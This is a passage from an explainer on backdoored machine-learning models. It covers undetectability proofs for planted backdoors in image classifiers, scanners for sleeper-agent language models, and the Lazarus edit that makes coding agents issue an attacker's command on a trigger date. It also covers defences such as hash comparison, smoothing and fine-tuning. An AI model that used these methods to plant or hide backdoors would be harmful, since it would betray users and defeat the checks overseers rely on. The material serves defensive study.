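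The bank can still reduce the number of choices. If it took fifteen of the twenty decisions from a published standard that neither side wrote, 32 recipes would remain, and Snoogle's chance of finding the one-in-a-thousand model would fall to about 3 per cent. The publicly drawn seed should also determine the order of the examples, since Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by changing only that order. The choice of data is much harder to standardise. Two reasonable choices of which customers to include can produce models that treat some applicants differently, and the proof will be equally valid for either model.

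## Learned weights: inspection, comparison and repair

Most people who use someone else's model have no proof of training to check. Anyone can publish a model on a site such as Hugging Face, and people who download it get a file of weights and perhaps a description. They can inspect the weights, compare them with an earlier version, or try to make the model safe without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

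### The missing reference distribution

The entries of an untampered frozen random layer should follow a bell curve, so an inspector knows what to check for. Nobody can describe the distribution that untampered trained weights should follow, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem. For a matrix of random numbers, theory predicts how much the numbers can vary along any direction, so a strong enough planted direction would exceed that limit and be detectable. Trained weights can exceed the limit without any tampering, because ordinary learning, such as learning to tell ships from trucks, also increases their variation along particular directions.

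The bank could estimate the distribution of weights that honest training produces by training a few hundred clean loan models, but it hired Snoogle so that it would not have to train any. Without this reference distribution, "tampered" has no exact meaning, because nobody can say which weights an honest run would not have produced.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues deal with this by making a reference of their own. They take an honestly trained image classifier and add normally distributed noise to some columns of weights in its final layers. The noise is weak enough to leave nearly all of the classifier's answers unchanged, so they count the noised model as clean. To plant a backdoor, they add the same noise and a small extra component. A column w then becomes

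w + η in the clean reference, and w + η + ξs in the backdoored model,

where η is the noise, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries and ξ is a random number. Subtracting w and rescaling leaves the two distributions of the sparse PCA problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient test can tell apart. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of the 255 brightness steps. It pushes the image's internal representation along the secret direction, and the altered layers pass the push on until the attacker's chosen class wins.

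Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of classifier on three image sets: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the classifier, and the rate ranged from 60.8 to 95.5 per cent across the other two sets.

They then ran three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. They scored each detector by the gap between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean ones, so 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than guessing. The average was 0.12, which overstates the detectors' performance because the scoring ignored the sign of the gap. In one combination, Neural Cleanse, the best known of the three, flagged 10 per cent of the backdoored models and 30 per cent of the clean ones, which counted as 0.2. If such reversals count against the detectors, the average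 falls to about 0.05.

Measuring accuracy works better for some of these models. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the full backdoor cut the average accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a tester who rejected every ResNet-18 below 85 per cent would catch about nine in ten backdoored models and reject hardly any clean ones. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow, so it is consistent with this result, but it gives a backdoored ResNet-18 little protection from detection at its actual size. The vision transformer, a newer design, is more worrying because it lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the trigger worked 99.6 per cent of the time.

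### Whether a noised model is a fair reference

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noised model, because that model behaves like the honest one, and must therefore pass the backdoored model too. Eggen and colleagues object that the noised weights would not occur naturally.

The objection matters in practice because an honest seller has no reason to add noise. A bank could refuse every model that showed signs of added noise, just as it could refuse every obfuscated model, and would turn away almost no honest sellers. The theorem doesn't show that the noise is hard to detect, but nobody has shown that it is easy either, and the missing reference distribution makes detecting it difficult too.

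The proof holds even if the tester has the original classifier, because the original weights can be subtracted. But a tester with the original would see that someone had changed certain columns. They couldn't tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor, but they could reject the file without knowing.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by comparing their backdoored networks with ordinary trained ones. They train a classifier with one extra layer and stretch that layer's weights along a direction that already separates two classes, such as deer and horses. They then merge the layer into the next one so the network has its usual shape. They tried this on 16 pairs of classes from photographs and medical images. With a matching trigger, the backdoored networks mistook 85 to 100 per cent of pictures from one class for the other.

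Some of that success was not due to the backdoor, since the same triggers also worked on clean networks, in 0 to 96 per cent of cases depending on the test. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0 to 89 per cent in one test on blood cells, but only from 91 to 95 per cent in a test where the aim was to make the network mistake cars for trucks.

Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that these networks are undetectable. The proof that inspired their method requires a randomly chosen secret direction, but a tester could estimate the direction they use in the same way as the attacker. They expect even a tester who knew the direction to fail, because honest training produces similar stretching. They also tested the backdoors against seven existing defences. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, and most kept working after the researchers pruned the networks, limited the size of the weights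 or added noise to them. But none of the seven defences checks for stretching along the estimated direction, which is the test that the conjecture is about.

### A scanner for language models

Detection has worked better for language models backdoored through poisoned training data. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent if it behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that reveal these models.

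A backdoored model memorizes its poisoned examples unusually well. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often outputs some of those examples, including the trigger. The trigger also has a distinctive effect inside the model. When processing the rest of the prompt, the model draws very little on the trigger's tokens, and its output becomes much more predictable. Finally, parts of the trigger phrase can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Microsoft tested, a single one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative trigger words could set off backdoors.

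*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on these signs. It collects 510 outputs from the suspect model, picks out recurring strings and scores them by their effect inside the model. It then adds the ten best-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change. The scanner needs the weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

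It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent. The backdoors also varied little, as the researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves and each of the 47 responded to one of two trigger phrases.

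Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other types, such as triggers inserted to mark ownership. A trigger that depends on the topic of a conversation has no fixed phrase for the model to reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The test sampled outputs in only one way, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might have found more.

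### A backdoor in seven neurons

An attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need poisoned data, so the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, called Lazarus, on AI agents that can run commands on a computer. The attacker rewrites a few dormant neurons, which are units in the network that have almost no effect on ordinary inputs. The altered neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears, such as a particular date, and then force the model to write a command. Each one supplies about one token, but a command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program.

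The researchers altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights. The model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. In a larger model, the success rate was 51 to 84 per cent, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the neurons. They measured these rates on recorded sessions, not on agents acting freely. The edit would be hard to detect with ordinary tests, because the larger model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks before the edit and 37 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

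Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the idea in February 2026. AI agents can also find the altered neurons. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models up to two hours to inspect each of 217 weight files, 114 of which had been edited, without an original for comparison. They also used the agents' analysis to build a small statistical detector, which checks for neurons with unusually large or small weights and for other patterns the attack creates.

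| Examiner | Edited files flagged | Clean files flagged | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | Gave no verdict on the other 99% of clean files |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | Called 41.2% of edited files clean |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | Tested on 66 of the files |

The detector's false alarms would be a serious problem on a large public site. If 100 of 100,000 models contained such an edit, the detector would find about 91 of them but would also flag about 9,700 clean models, so only about one alarm in 107 would be genuine. It has also been tested on only one kind of edit, in variants of three models, and some of the files used to build it were closely related to those used to test it. Its performance on edits made by other methods is unknown.

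### Why scanners can succeed although the theorems hold

The scanners' successes don't contradict the undetectability theorems. Each scanner looks for traces left by one way of planting a backdoor, such as memorised examples or oversized neurons. The theorems show that other ways leave no trace an efficient test could find. A detection rate of 88 per cent was measured on models the researchers chose, so it may not hold against an attacker who can read about the scanner before choosing a method.

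A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests. Suppose the bank thinks a language model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner finds nothing. If every attacker used a kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner detects 88 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.12 per cent. If half of them used a kind that it can't detect, the chance would fall only to about 0.56 per cent. The bank has no good way to know which figure is closer. An alarm is more informative when it comes with a working trigger, because the bank can test the trigger itself.

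However, the theorems don't give attackers a practical method for language models. Obfuscation takes far too much computation, and Choudhary and colleagues tested their construction only on image classifiers. For now, someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a large language model has to hope that the scanners in use will miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make that more likely by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

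### Comparison with the original

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. His team's detector runs without them, but its error rates support his claim.

If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough, and it detects an edit to seven neurons as easily as an edit to all of them. The check takes very little computation and raises an alarm only if the file has changed. The user should repeat it whenever the system loads the file, because an intruder could alter the weights after the first check.

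If the file is supposed to be a fine-tuned version, its weights will differ from the original's, so the user has to judge whether the differences look normal. Microsoft's security team says that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons usually involve large changes to a few groups of weights. A comparison should therefore expose Lazarus, but it would be less useful against fine-tuning on poisoned data, which also changes the weights broadly.

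Many people run a compressed version of a model, with weights rounded to fewer digits, and its hash can't match the original's. If the publisher names the exact compression program and settings, a user can compress the original file the same way and compare the result with the compressed version they have. This is another use of transparent derivation, and it takes far less computing power than repeating the training.

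A signature also proves who issued the file, though not that the issuer was honest. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests, which also record which model a file came from and how its publisher fine-tuned it. But a manifest contains only what the signer chose to write, and if an employee alters the weights before the company signs them, the altered file still gets a valid signature. If Snoogle trained the backdoored loan model itself, the bank would have no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

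### Averaging over noisy inputs

A bank that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to make the backdoor useless. One approach is randomised smoothing, described earlier, which takes a vote over the model's answers to noisy copies of an input. Its certificate holds for any model, including a backdoored one, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius can't change the answer.

The protection from smoothing depends on the size of the trigger, measured as the length of the change to the input. In the earlier example, an image whose noisy copies got the same answer 99 per cent of the time had a radius of 0.58, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A Dilithium2 signature in the lowest-order bits of a photograph, like those Ngo and colleagues used, changes about half of 19,360 values by 1/255 each. The total change has a length of 0.39, which is within that radius, so smoothing would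 defeat it.

The pattern used by Choudhary and colleagues can be much larger. If it changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum, its length is 5.2. To certify the answer against such a change, the bank would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white. With that much noise, the model could no longer recognise anything. Weaker noise might still stop the trigger from working, but without any guarantee. The method also doesn't transfer directly to trigger phrases in text, because words have no brightness values to add noise to.

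### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor of any size without detecting it. The user only queries the model and doesn't need its weights. The methods rely on a known pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change, rather than on any property of the model.

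A linear rule shows the idea most simply. Suppose the correct score for an application with two entries, a and b, is the remainder when 3a + 7b is divided by 100. For the entries 20 and 13, the score is 51. Snoogle's model has learned the rule but returns 90 here because the application contains a trigger. The bank doesn't know the numbers 3 and 7, only that the rule is linear.

To avoid submitting the entries 20 and 13 directly, the bank first submits two random numbers, say 45 and 82, and the model returns 9. The bank then adds these numbers to the entries and submits the sums, 65 and 95, and the model returns 60. Because the rule is linear, the difference, 51, is the correct score for the original application. The model never receives the trigger, since each of the two inputs is completely random on its own.

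If the model is wrong on at most 1 per cent of random inputs, each such pair of questions gives the right score at least 98 per cent of the time. The bank can use 11 random pairs and take the most common result. That result will be wrong less than once in ten million attempts.

Real data aren't remainders, and adding a random number to an input can produce one unlike the model's training data. The paper therefore develops versions that repair the model's answer to one input at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. Another version repairs the whole model at once if the correct answers are close to a function dominated by a few large Fourier terms (simple repeating patterns).

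These conditions rule out most current uses of AI. No simple formula of this kind describes which pixels make a face or which words make a good answer, and a bank that knew its lending rule was linear might need only a modest amount of data to fit it without Snoogle. The result is still important because it shows that a backdoor can be removable even when it is undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their own attack that researchers should work more on defences that don't depend on detection.

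### Fine-tuning the model on clean data

Fine-tuning is the most practical repair because it works on any model and needs no assumption about the correct answers. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their backdoored classifiers for 20 passes over about 400 to 700 clean images. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
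|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet (a small, simple network) | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The bank couldn't tell from the model's accuracy which of these results it had got. After one pass, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent, close to the clean version's 80.2 per cent, but the trigger worked as well as before. Using more images or fine-tuning all the layers might have removed more of the backdoors.

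Backdoors in language models can also be hard to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with several kinds of safety training. The backdoors survived, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested. This method trains a model to behave well even when its internal calculations are disturbed.

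Someone who already knows the trigger can intervene more precisely. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Blocking certain internal features suppressed the switch. The features that best revealed the trigger didn't always control the behaviour, so a defender who finds such a feature can't assume that removing it will disable the backdoor.

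An attacker can also prepare a model to resist fine-tuning. In the extreme case, described earlier, the model takes a majority vote among three copies of a network, and fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged. But a buyer who noticed the copies could keep only one and fine-tune it. Nobody has shown how to combine such complete resistance with white-box undetectability in an ordinary deep network.

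Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned their own networks for only five passes because they accept that enough fine-tuning would in effect retrain the network and remove the backdoor. A bank with the data and computing power for that much fine-tuning could instead train a network from random weights generated from a seed it trusts.
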